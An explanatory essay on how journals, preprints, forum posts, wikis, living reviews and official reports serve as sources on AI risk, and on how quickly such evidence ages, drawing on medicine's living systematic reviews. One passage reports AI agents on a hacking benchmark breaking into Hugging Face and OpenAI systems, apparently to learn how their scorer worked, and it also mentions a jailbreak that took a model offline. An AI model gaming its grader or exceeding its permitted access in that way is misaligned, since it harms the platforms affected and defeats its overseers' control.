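# Living reviews, wikis, forum posts and journal papers as sources on AI risk

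## What are the ways to publish an answer about AI risk?

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause serious harm through misuse, malfunction or their effects on society as a whole. People who study it publish in journals, at conferences, on preprint servers and internet forums, and in wikis, government-backed reports and reviews that their authors keep revising for years. These formats differ in who checks a text before publication, who can change it later and who takes responsibility for it, all of which affect how far a reader can rely on an answer.

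An AI strategy question is a question about how fast AI will advance, which dangers are likely or which safeguards work, where somebody's decision depends on the answer. One example is when AI will match human researchers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the second International AI Safety Report under a mandate from the governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, find three paths to 2030 plausible: progress could slow, keep its pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI starts to speed up AI research. Another example is whether current safeguards work. Companies test their models for dangerous abilities, train them to refuse harmful requests and monitor how people use them, but Bengio and colleagues judge that no combination of such measures is perfectly reliable. A third example is how likely we are to lose control of AI, meaning that AI systems operate outside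 anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Experts disagree widely about this. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would detect the danger in time.

No single experiment settles any of these questions. Answering them means combining the findings of many studies into one account, which researchers call evidence synthesis, and the findings change as companies release new models. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting early can mean ineffective or even harmful rules, while waiting for firm evidence can leave society exposed. Policymakers therefore want answers that are both well checked and recent, but checking takes time.

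### The formats

A journal or conference paper goes through peer review, in which independent experts check the manuscript before acceptance. In computer science, conferences review papers as much as journals do. The text does not change after publication. It usually has a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that leads to the paper even if its web address changes. The named authors are responsible for the content. If somebody finds an error, the journal can publish a correction or a retraction, a public notice that readers should no longer rely on the paper.

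A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before peer review, or without it. Most preprints on AI go to arXiv, a free server for mathematics, physics, computing and some neighbouring fields. Volunteer moderators check that a submission fits the subject and meets basic scholarly standards, but they do not referee it. Authors can replace their text, and each replacement gets a new version number under the same permanent identifier. According to *Submission Version Availability*, withdrawing a paper adds a version that gives the reason but contains no paper, and readers can still open the earlier versions. By contrast, according to the *SSRN Retraction and Removal Policy*, SSRN, a preprint server owned by the publisher Elsevier, may withdraw a preprint when a journal retracts the matching article, and it then removes the PDF and the abstract.

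A forum post goes directly onto a site such as LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA (effective altruism) Forum, where readers comment in public. Much writing on AI risk ends up on forums partly because arXiv typically turns away opinion pieces, proposals for future research and very short work, according to its *Policies for specific content types*. Forum posts get only light checking before they appear. LessWrong's moderators review every new user's first submission and reject some with an explanation, as they announced in *New Rejected Content Section*. The Alignment Forum, which is for technical research, restricts who can post. In the discussion of *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, someone from the team that set the site up recalled that nearly all the researchers they had talked to did not want to join an open forum, because the quality of open forums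 was so low. Members' posts also appear on LessWrong, and members can promote LessWrong posts and comments to the Alignment Forum, as its *Welcome and FAQ* explains. Authors can edit their posts at any time, and readers normally see only the current text.

A wiki, such as Wikipedia, is a set of linked reference pages, organised by topic, that editors revise over time. The EA Forum also has one. Its entry *AI Alignment Forum* has a few sentences on the older site that the Alignment Forum replaced and on the new site's launch (a test version in July 2018 and the full site that October). It also quotes the founders about their purpose and lists forum posts on the subject. On most wiki pages, no one person is responsible for the content, and edits go live without review. Other editors can undo an edit, and the page history keeps earlier revisions.

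A living literature review is an online collection of articles that sums up research on one subject. Usually, one named expert keeps it up to date. Clancy (2024), in *What is a Living Literature Review?*, makes that expert responsible for quality and accuracy, because readers who follow a single author can judge over time how much to trust the author's judgement. Matt Clancy writes such a review, New Things Under the Sun, about social science research on innovation. After a reader, Misha Teplitskiy, pointed out further papers on whether peer review scores predict later success, Clancy added a section on them (*September 2023 Updates*). Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which funds this work, lists 13 such reviews in *Living Literature Reviews*, including the AI Accountability Review by Nick Diakopoulos.

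A living systematic review is updated using a fixed method. In any systematic review, a format found mostly in medicine, a team writes down in advance how it will search for studies and which ones it will include, so that another team could repeat the work. In the living version, the team keeps searching and adds new studies as they appear. Elliott, Turner and colleagues (2014), in *Living Systematic Reviews*, proposed matching the amount of checking to the size of the change. If the search finds nothing new, the team just enters the new search date. If new studies hardly move the result, an editor's check may be enough. If they change the estimates or conclusions significantly, the review goes back to peer reviewers, who have to be quick. Readers cite the review with its version number or date. *Living systematic review* (2017), in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*, suggests that the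 format may matter most in fields where evidence emerges rapidly, remains uncertain and could change policy. AI risk fits that description, but it is less clear that the field has enough comparable studies, such as medicine's repeated trials of the same drug.

A living database holds structured records, which its maintainers extend in numbered versions. To build the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024) searched for existing lists of AI risks, extracted each risk and classified it by cause (human or AI, intentional or not, before or after release) and by kind of harm. The first version, in August 2024, held about 770 categories of risk from 43 documents. The fourth, in December 2025, holds more than 1,700 from 74. The update interval (the time between published versions) was four months, then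 four again, then eight. Anyone can suggest an addition through a public form, and the team decides whether to include it. The text describing a database can lag behind its records. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) opens with the new total of over 1,700 risks but further down still gives over 1,600 from 65 documents, a count that fits the previous version.

Governments commission scientists to write official scientific reports. These belong to the grey literature, meaning reports that governments, companies, institutes and charities publish outside journals. The UK government appointed the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report. Outside specialists read early drafts. Then a panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from industry and civil society comment on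 the whole report. The writers decide what to take from these comments, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility. Under the procedures in the UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the writers may record dissenting views where experts cannot agree. Each edition is a separate document. The preprint record of Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both a UK government report number and an arXiv identifier.

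The table sets the eight formats side by side. Practice varies within most rows, and the entries describe the usual case.

| Format | Who checks it before publication | Who can change it afterwards | Do old versions stay visible? | Permanent identifier | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal or conference paper | Independent experts and editors | Nobody rewrites it; the publisher can add a correction or retraction | Yes | Usually a DOI | The named authors |
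| Preprint | Moderators, for subject and basic standards | The authors, by posting a new version | Yes on arXiv; not always elsewhere | Yes | The named authors |
| Forum post | Nobody, or moderators for new users | The author | Not normally | No, only a web address | The author, sometimes under a pseudonym |
| Wiki | Nobody | Other editors; on Wikipedia, almost anyone | Yes, in the page history | A web address, often with a separate link for each revision | No single person |
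| Living literature review | The author; referees too if a journal hosts it | The author | Depends on the site | Rarely, outside journals | One named expert |
| Living systematic review | Peer reviewers and editors | The author team, with new review for large changes | Yes, by version or date | Usually a DOI | The author team |
| Living database | The maintainers | The maintainers, with suggestions from the public | Depends on the maintainers | Sometimes, through an accompanying paper | The project team |
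| Official scientific report | Outside experts and government nominees | The writers, in the next edition | Yes, as earlier editions | Usually a report number | The chair or the commissioning body |

### One claim in a journal and in a wiki

Suppose a team tests a filter meant to stop a chatbot from giving instructions for making a weapon. In January the filter blocks 95 of 100 attempts. The team sends a paper to a journal in March. A reviewer asks how well the filter works in languages that are rare in the chatbot's training data, a known weak point of such safeguards. The team runs more tests in June, and the figure falls to 90. The paper comes out in December, so its publication lag is six months. Publication lag is the time from the last data to publication or, for a review, from the last search for evidence to publication.

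The following February, another group finds a trick that gets past the filter half the time. The first paper still gives 90 out of 100, and will in ten years. That figure is accurate, because the team did observe it with the attacks it tried. The newer result needs its own paper, and a reader who finds only the older one will think the filter is better than it is. The journal would add a correction if the team had miscounted, or retract the paper if the data had turned out to be unreliable.

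The same claim could instead appear in a wiki. In January, on the day the team announces its first result, an editor writes that the filter blocks 95 of 100 attempts. Perhaps nobody asks about other languages. When the trick becomes known a year later, another editor changes the figure to "about half" and links to the new finding, so later visitors see the better number. But a civil servant who quoted the page in the autumn must now search its history to show where the quotation came from. If nobody makes the edit, the page still gives 95, a figure that the journal's reviewer would have caught, and it looks no older than the pages around it, whereas a journal paper has a date at the top.

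### Where living reviews came from

Before Wikipedia existed, physicists wanted both a stable record and a current one. According to Living Reviews in Relativity's *Credits* page, Bernard Schutz, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics in Germany, conceived a "living" review journal in 1994, and it went online on 26 January 1998. Schutz explained in a Max Planck Society interview, *In some respects, the Wikipedia of science*, that reviews take a huge amount of work and age very quickly on paper. Relativity was also growing fast, and new research students had no comprehensive reviews to start from, as Frankel (2025) recounts in *Living Reviews*. An early forerunner in medicine was the Oxford Database of Perinatal Trials, whose founders planned to update its overviews of trials as new data came in. Elliott and colleagues proposed the living systematic review under that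 name in 2014. Social science followed with single-author reviews such as New Things Under the Sun, and the 2025 paper *AI-Augmented Clearinghouse to Facilitate Evidence-Based Decision-Making and Social Spending* applies the medical format to social policy.

The physicists' journal had to decide whether an updated article is still the same article, which matters for counting citations. Schutz told Frankel that every update technically became a new article, but the written rules, in Living Reviews in Relativity's *Update Guidelines*, treat small and major updates differently. A short revision, such as an extra paragraph and some new references, goes to one editor and keeps the article's publication number, with the changes marked. A major update goes through full refereeing again and gets a new number, and readers can still reach the old text through the article history. Under these rules,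 a review that cited the imaginary filter at 90 out of 100 could report the new trick within the year, and readers could still find the text the civil servant quoted. However, only the authors may make or approve changes. After an author died, the editors debated what to do and left that review unchanged. In such a case, they can only commission a new one.

### How the formats mix

A piece of work often passes through several of these formats. A forum post may draw useful comments, then become a preprint and finally a conference paper. The AI Risk Repository has been a preprint and a living database since August 2024, and Slattery and colleagues' *The AI risk repository* (2026) appeared in the journal *Patterns* about nineteen months later, on 30 March 2026. The journal paper's count of 1,725 risks is fixed, but the database will exceed it if the team keeps adding to it.

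The 74 documents that Slattery and colleagues collected are also mixed: 25 peer-reviewed articles, 8 conference papers, 26 preprints and 15 reports. More than half therefore came from outside journals and conferences. The count has no category for forum posts or wiki pages. This may reflect the selection rules more than the field, since the team excluded some documents because they were the wrong type.

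In October 2025 arXiv's computer science section announced, in *Attention Authors* (2025), that it would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. The Decoder reported that moderators faced a flood of such papers, many of them AI-generated and some little more than annotated bibliographies. Authors can still post ordinary research papers before peer review. In 2026 arXiv added a penalty for authors who submit AI output that they have plainly not checked, such as text with invented references. They are banned for a year and must then get each paper accepted at a peer-reviewed venue before posting it, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. The rule on reviews matters more for AI strategy questions, because a survey of the evidence on loss of control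 is a review article. Until a journal or conference accepts it, its author can't post it in that section of arXiv and has to use another server, an institute's own report series, a personal website or a forum.

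## How quickly do answers about AI risk go out of date?

Answers about what AI can currently do go out of date within months. One example is how well AI systems do on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test for which specialists in more than 100 subjects wrote the questions. In October 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) reported that leading systems answered about 25% of the questions correctly, up from about 5% at the start of that year. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% when it could use tools (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

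The tools account for some of that last jump. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, hugobowne reports that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% on its own and 64.7% with web search and code execution. If tools add about eight points, most of the rise since 2025 still reflects real improvement. Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions and still scored 53%. Other measures also rose quickly. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of the software tasks that the best systems complete half the time. Between January and August 2025, the length of those tasks grew from about 40 minutes of human work to over two hours.

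Accounts of incidents can change just as fast. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI first reported that the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that the agents seem to have been mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked.

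The investigators' understanding changed as they worked. At first they thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept turning up in the messages, was a stage of a project. On their third visit, in mid-August, they learned that it was the name of an agent. Because the team was working fast and had over a thousand very long transcripts to read, it handed much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". The investigation covered only the period up to 13 July, so it left out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's systems.

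### How far behind are published papers?

In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, estimates that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Hobbhahn adds that three months at the frontier, among the most capable models of the day, "is like three years in the rest of the world".

That ratio is a figure of speech, but *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) measures the delay in 1,845 publications that test large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The latest of these came out on 28 November 2026. For each publication, Gabashvili counted the days from the release of the newest model tested to the day the publication went online. The median was 474 days overall, 504.5 for journal articles, 509 for conference papers and 218 for preprints. The time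 from testing to publication is usually shorter, since researchers can rarely test a model before its release.

Most of this delay comes before peer review. Gabashvili found submission dates for 545 journal articles. At submission, the newest model tested in each article was a median of 299 days old, and publication took another 137 days. Preprints tested newer models even when Gabashvili measured the age of the journal articles' models at submission. However, the preprints and journal articles came from different studies, so people who post preprints may work faster or pick newer models.

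Age in days also understates how outdated the tested models are, because companies now replace models sooner. The median age of the tested models fell slightly between 2025 and 2026, from 557 days to 531. Yet in 2026, 97% of the publications came out after the tested model had a successor, compared with 69% in 2023. Gabashvili could not identify a successor for every model, and the sample leans towards medicine, so these figures may not hold for research on AI risk.

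Papers can be out of date partly because of which models researchers choose, as well as because research is slow. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that the average age of the newest model named in medical papers rose from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen in mid-2026. Randomised trials, the most rigorous studies, tested models with a median age of 21 months, compared with three for preprints. But 62% of the trials had tested a model family that its developer no longer updated, compared with 16% of the preprints. Among studies of model families still being updated, trials were no further behind than other work. That comparison includes only 22 trials, but it suggests that researchers could close much of the gap by choosing newer models, or by designing trials so that they can swap the model partway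 through.

Readers often can't tell how old a result is. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined papers that test LLMs in medicine, law, coding, education and science. Only 18.4% of the full texts give the date of the tests. They estimate that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. A policymaker who reads that AI fails at some task may therefore be reading about a cheap model from two years ago.

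Gringras and Salahshoor also compared the tested models with the best model available at the time of testing, using an index of general ability. The median gap across papers was 10.45 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which were released about nine months apart. But the researchers had to estimate the testing date for most papers. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and had a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points.

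### One survey in four formats

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2023 and published the survey as a wiki page, a preprint, forum posts and a journal article. The wiki page, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), came first and is dated 17 August 2023, before anyone had taken the survey. The survey ran in October, ending on the 24th, and had 2,778 participants who had published at leading AI venues.

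In January 2024, less than three months later, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) released the results as a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. That month AI Impacts also posted a summary with six charts on the EA Forum and LessWrong, and updated the wiki page on the 29th. The journal article, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, came out under the same title in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, two years after the fieldwork.

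The main forecast is the same in the preprint and the journal article. Taken together, the participants gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2022 survey, that date was 2060. Readers who waited for the journal article got this result 21 months later.

The article added the 2022 survey's results alongside those from 2023, more on whether the people who answered differed from those who didn't, and a test showing that the 13-year shift was very unlikely to be chance. It also compares the results with other forecasts, such as those on the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median date for artificial general intelligence fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Finally, it corrects an error in the preprint, which said that participants gave all but four of 39 tasks at least even odds of being feasible for AI within ten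 years, but then listed six exceptions. The article gives the number as six.

The wiki page has details that a short paper would leave out, such as the results by seniority, and a link to the anonymised answers. It also has an error in the results for a question about whether users in 2028 will be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices. The page lists 5% of respondents as thinking this very unlikely, whereas the journal article lists 26%, and the page's percentages for that question add up to only 80. AI Impacts last edited the page in July 2025, and in May 2026 it still linked to the preprint and not to the article.

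The forum posts were the shortest version, but they drew objections from readers. One reader commented on the LessWrong copy of AI Impacts' summary, arguing that the survey's milestones are a poor guide to danger because AI could kill everyone before it reached any of them. This criticism is about what the survey measures, so it could not be resolved with better statistics.

All four versions rest on answers from October 2023, and some of those answers are already out of date. Participants gave AI a 50% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. In November 2026 Understanding AI reported, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, that Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, with Anthropic's Claude. The proof came only 13 months after the journal published the forecast,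 although Alpöge guided the approach and a 50% chance by 2050 left room for an earlier success.

### How old is the evidence a reader finds?

The age of the evidence in a document depends on its publication lag, L, and its update interval, U. On the day a version comes out, its newest evidence is already L old. It then ages until the next version replaces it, by which time it is L + U old. If t is the time since the last version, the age is L + t, and for a reader who arrives at a random moment t is equally likely to be anything between 0 and U. Its average is therefore U/2, which gives:

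average age = L + U/2

maximum age = L + U

For a yearly report with a two-month lag, L is 2 and U is 12. A reader finds evidence that is 2 + 6 = 8 months old on average and 14 months old at most. Updating the report every six months lowers the average to 2 + 3 = 5 months and the maximum to 8.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam show roughly how much difference those three months make. Between January and October 2025, the leading score rose by a little over two points a month. At that pace, readers of the yearly report would on average see a score about 18 points too low, and readers of the half-yearly report one about 11 points too low. Bengio and colleagues said they added updates between the yearly editions of the International AI Safety Report because of the speed of change.

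Cutting a month from the publication lag makes the evidence a month newer for every reader, while cutting a month from the update interval makes it only half a month newer on average. But a yearly report with a two-month lag has only two months of lag to cut, so updating it more often would help more. If nobody updates a text, its evidence keeps getting older. The survey article came out 24 months after its fieldwork, and by December 2026 its evidence was more than three years old.

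The formula assumes that readers arrive evenly over time, find the latest version and read text that the authors have fully updated. If most people read a report in the week it comes out, the average age will be close to L. If the authors revise only some chapters, each chapter has its own update interval, so a report with a new date on its cover can still contain old evidence.

### How long do medical reviews last?

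Old evidence can still be right, so we can't tell from a review's age whether its conclusions still hold. In the classic study of this, *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007), Shojania, Sampson and colleagues took 100 systematic reviews of drugs, devices and procedures, published between 1995 and 2005, and looked for later evidence that would have changed each review's advice to doctors. The typical review covered 13 studies and 2,663 participants.

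Shojania and colleagues counted two kinds of change as a signal that a review needed updating. The first was a numerical change, in which a main result, or any result on deaths, gained or lost statistical significance, or the size of the effect changed by at least half. The second was a change in substance, such as newly discovered harm, a very different verdict on how well the treatment worked, or a new caveat that would affect doctors' decisions. They then used survival analysis, which statisticians developed to study how long patients live and which can include reviews that were still up to date when the study ended.

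A signal appeared for 57 of the 100 reviews, and the median time from publication to a signal was 5.5 years. But 23% of the reviews had one within two years, 15% had one within one year, and 7% were already out of date when they were published. Publication lag explains part of this, since only 4% had a signal within a year of their last search for studies. Reviews of heart and circulation treatments went out of date faster, as did reviews whose original studies disagreed. One weakness is that the team judged the signals without help from specialists in each treatment.

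If three months in AI were like three years elsewhere, a median of 5.5 years would shrink to five and a half months. None of the studies of AI papers above tests this, because they measure how old or how capable the tested models are, whereas Shojania and colleagues measured whether conclusions changed. Gabashvili warns that a newer model does not in itself invalidate an older finding, so the 97% of papers with a superseded model can't be compared with the 7% of medical reviews that were out of date at publication.

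### Which answers last?

Answers about capabilities age fast because any new model can change them. Answers about safeguards can age even faster, since a single successful attack may be enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the company's report on the model's abilities and safety, is dated 9 June 2026 and lists corrections from 11 June. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the US government forced Anthropic to take the model offline three days after its release because of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Reporting a flaw can also help make the report obsolete, because companies seem eager, according to Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), to train their models in response to criticism.

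Conceptual arguments last longer than test scores, which a new model can make out of date. In 2014, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a system pursuing a goal that leaves out something people care about will often push that thing to an extreme. AI Impacts asked researchers about this argument in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2023, 54% of respondents said the problem was very important or among the most important in the field. The argument will go out of date only if someone finds a fault in the reasoning or shows that AI systems don't pursue goals in this way.

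Historical base rates (how often something has happened in the past) also change slowly. If 10 out of 100 past technologies improved in a sudden jump, one more that did so would raise the rate only from 10% to 10.9%. The greater risk is that AI turns out to be so unlike those technologies that the comparison no longer helps.

The survey's answers changed at different rates. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in all three surveys, according to Grace and colleagues. This stability doesn't make 5% correct, and the average answer fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023.

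Tests of old models can stay useful. Reiter (2026) argues in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting* that when several obsolete models all fail in the same way, their shared failure may point to a basic limit of the technology. Researchers can check this by running the same test on the newest model.

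## What happened when medicine tried living systematic reviews?

Medical reviews used to take years to include new studies, and their updates were usually late. When Elliott and colleagues proposed the living systematic review in 2014, they cited an analysis of 792 study reports on neurotrauma (injuries to the brain and spinal cord), in which the median time from a study's publication to its appearance in a systematic review ranged from 2.5 to 6.5 years. Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews of health care, used to recommend an update every two years, but authors usually took three or four, according to Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues (2024) in *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review*.

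Elliott and colleagues thought the problem was how people worked. Assembling authors for an update was often hard, and publishing one took many months, leaving readers with only the old version in the meantime. The group proposed replacing occasional bursts of intense work with continuous, moderate effort.

### How the method works

Cochrane (2019) turned this idea into a procedure after trying it on five pilot reviews. Its guidance reserves the method for questions that meet three conditions from the 2017 paper *Living systematic review*. The answer must be a priority for decision-makers, the existing evidence must leave it uncertain, and new studies that could change it must be on the way. Review authors judge the uncertainty with GRADE, a system for rating how far a body of evidence supports a conclusion. Another trial probably won't change a conclusion already rated "high", so there is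 little point in searching every month.

The team behind a living review first publishes a protocol that sets how often it will search for new studies, what kind of finding will lead to an update and when the work will end. It then completes an ordinary systematic review, called the baseline, and adds later studies to it.

From then on, the team runs the same search every month in the main databases of medical papers and in trial registers, where researchers list trials that may not have results yet. It can check other sources, such as conference proceedings, every three or six months. At least two authors screen the search results, first by title and abstract and then by reading the full text of papers that look relevant.

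As in the 2014 proposal, how the team responds to new studies depends on how much they matter. Each month an editor posts a note with the latest search date and any new studies that probably won't change the conclusions, which the team adds later if the editors agree. If the new evidence is likely to matter, the team starts a full update and tells readers when to expect it, while the monthly searches continue. Teams that expect many new studies can instead update on a fixed schedule, such as every four months.

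Deciding whether a new result matters takes judgement. A new study might reverse the direction of an effect, reveal a serious harm, be the first to cover a group of patients, or change the GRADE rating. Butler and colleagues, who run a living review of e-cigarettes for quitting smoking, considered an update when the first study of pregnant women appeared. When it isn't clear whether a result matters, they suggest adding it to the analysis to see what changes.

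A full update goes back to editors and peer reviewers, who can focus on what has changed. Publishers disagree about whether the result is a new publication, a question the relativity journal also faced. Cochrane gives every version its own DOI, which spreads a review's citations across its versions. The *BMJ* keeps one DOI for all versions and adds a note to the abstract with the update number, according to *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* (Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues, 2023).

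Authors and editors should check once a year whether the three conditions still hold. If they don't, or if money or people run out, the team stops maintaining the review as a living one. Ideally it publishes one last update, removes the wording about monthly searches, and explains when and why the searches stopped. When Cochrane issued its guidance in December 2019, none of its living reviews had yet been retired in this way.

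### Cochrane's 25 reviews of COVID-19

The first large test came a few months later, with COVID-19. Heron and colleagues judge that the disease met the conditions for living reviews in general, because decisions were urgent and the evidence was uncertain and growing fast. By the end of February 2022, five databases held more than 314,000 articles and preprints about it.

*Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) covers all 25 living reviews of COVID-19 that Cochrane had published by June 2023, mostly about treatments. Thirteen had received no updates, eight had received one and only four had received more than one. Even so, 20 still carried the living label.

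To find out what the reviews were missing, De Silva and colleagues compared 16 reviews of treatment or prevention that were still living with a fuller list of randomised trials, maintained by the team behind Australia's living COVID-19 guidelines. They left out trials that compared one active drug with another, trials known only from press releases, and trials with retracted or doubtful data, which left 241 that fitted the reviews. The review teams had included, or considered and rejected, 118 of these and had listed four as awaiting assessment. The other 119 were missing. Only one of the 16 reviews had no gaps, and the typical review had dealt with five trials and missed six.

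The searches worked well. Only one of the missing trials, a preprint with 64 participants, had been available when the authors last searched. Another 69, with over 22,000 participants in total, came out after the latest version of the review. The remaining 49, with over 14,000 participants in total, appeared after the authors submitted a review to Cochrane but before Cochrane published it.

The median time from search to publication was 152 days, and reviews with updates typically came out 410 days after the previous version. With these as the publication lag and the update interval, the age formula gives:

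average age = 152 + 410/2 = 357 days

maximum age = 152 + 410 = 562 days

So a reader who arrived at a random moment would find evidence about a year old on average, and more than 18 months old at worst. This is a rough estimate, because the 152 days cover all 44 published versions and the 410 days cover only the 12 reviews that had updates. It also makes the collection as a whole look more current than it is, because the other 13 reviews had no updates and their evidence keeps getting older.

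Part of the delay happened at Cochrane, which reorganised its editorial work during the pandemic. Among the versions with a known submission date, 18 of the 19 submitted before October 2021 were published within three months. None of the 13 submitted later were published that quickly, and ten took more than six months. One author told De Silva and colleagues that peer review had lasted half a year. Another said their team worked much faster than the editors, and that "by the time it gets published, it's out of date again".

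The six authors interviewed had worked on 14 of the 25 reviews between them, and also described other causes. As the pandemic eased, people went back to their normal jobs, and those who also treated patients found it especially hard to keep going. Grants ended, and some teams carried on with their institutions' own money, but the review then became one research task among many. Poor studies also multiplied faster than good ones, particularly among studies of diagnostic tests. One team retired its review because screening them no longer improved what it could tell people.

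Most of the authors admitted that their searches were old but believed that their conclusions still held. They may be right, since De Silva and colleagues counted the 119 missing trials but did not test whether adding them would have changed any result. But the 12 reviews that did have updates give some reason for doubt. In the latest versions, the authors reported changed conclusions for six and no change for two, and didn't say for the other four. Teams are more likely to update a review when they expect its conclusions to change, so the share with changed conclusions would probably be lower among the neglected reviews.

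Readers couldn't tell a neglected review from one whose authors were still monitoring the evidence. "Nobody knows what we are thinking," one author said. In its guidance, Cochrane had asked for a status note every month, but only one of the 20 reviews still in living mode gave readers a way to see studies found after publication. That review, on the drug Paxlovid, had a public spreadsheet on another website. In 2016 Cochrane proposed labels such as "up to date" and "update pending" for all its reviews, but never used them. De Silva and colleagues call reviews that are living in name only "zombie" reviews, and warn that these could damage trust in well-maintained ones.

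Turner and McDonald helped write Cochrane's guidance and say they believe in living reviews. If that affected their study, it probably made their conclusions more favorable.

### Why other counts differ

Three other research teams counted how often authors update living reviews. In *Comparison of Updates to Living Systematic Reviews Related to COVID-19*, Tiguman, Silva and Galvão followed reviews on all medical subjects from first publication. Heron and colleagues searched a World Health Organization database for titles on COVID-19. *The life and death of living systematic reviews* (2023) covers reviews on any subject and counts every version of each.

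| Source | Reviews counted | Counted up to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Silva and colleagues | 25 Cochrane reviews on COVID-19 | June 2023 | 48% updated |
| Tiguman and colleagues | 52 on any subject, first published by the end of 2020 | December 2021 | 60% updated |
| Heron and colleagues | 97 on COVID-19 | November 2022 | 35% updated |
| *The life and death of living systematic reviews* | 76 on any subject, 63% of them about COVID-19 | April 2021 | Median of two versions each |

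One reason for the gap between 60% and 35% is time. Every review in Tiguman and colleagues' sample had existed for at least a year, while Heron and colleagues included some that were only weeks or months old. But the starting date mattered as well. In Heron and colleagues' data, authors had updated seven of the nine reviews that began in the first half of 2020, and only seven of the 22 that began in the first half of 2021. Those later reviews had been out for at least 16 months, so their authors had had time for an update. The workload had grown, and by 2021 the urgency had probably begun to fade. (The paper's figures for each half-year add up to 40 updated reviews, not the 34 in its total, which would raise the share from 35% to 41%.)

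Tiguman and colleagues found that the first update took nine months on average for reviews of COVID-19 and 30 months for reviews of other subjects. Reviews in journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal, were more likely to be updated. A sample of early pandemic reviews in leading journals will therefore look better maintained than living reviews as a whole.

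Many of the reviews had no updates, despite the median of two versions. *Tailored PRISMA 2020 flow diagrams for living systematic reviews* (Kahale, Elkhoury and colleagues, 2022) sorted the 279 versions of the same 76 reviews into 31 protocols, 64 first versions, 138 partial updates and 46 full updates. A protocol followed by a review therefore counted as two versions, even though nothing had been updated. A partial update can be a short notice that makes sense only beside an earlier version. Full updates, which a reader could use on their own, averaged about 0.6 per review.

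*The life and death of living systematic reviews* also compares planned update schedules with actual ones. Among the 19 reviews that had promised an interval and published at least one update, updates typically came only 12% later than planned. But for eight of the 19, more than three times the planned interval had already passed since the latest version. Many teams seem to have kept close to their schedule for a while and then stopped, rather than gradually slowing down. None of the 76 reviews had a retirement notice in its latest version, and Heron and colleagues found no clear statement in any of their 97 reviews that the work had ended.

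A later survey extended the count to 168 reviews and again found that teams timed their updates very differently (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026, *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature*). De Silva and colleagues cite two further counts, which found updates for 38% of 213 living reviews on all topics and for roughly a quarter of 64 reviews on COVID-19. Whatever the definition, a large share of living reviews had no update while researchers tracked them.

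### Do clinical guidelines use them?

The first condition for a living review is that its question matters to decision-makers, because an update is only worth making if somebody acts on it. An overview from July 2026 examined 46 living reviews, made up of the 23 that Cochrane had published by June 2022 and 23 chosen at random from 113 published elsewhere. According to PubMed, the main index of medical papers, clinical practice guidelines had cited only ten of them, or 22%. That is a small share for a format meant for urgent decisions, but PubMed may miss guidelines that health ministries publish on their own websites, and without the same figure for ordinary systematic reviews it's hard to say whether 22% is unusually low.

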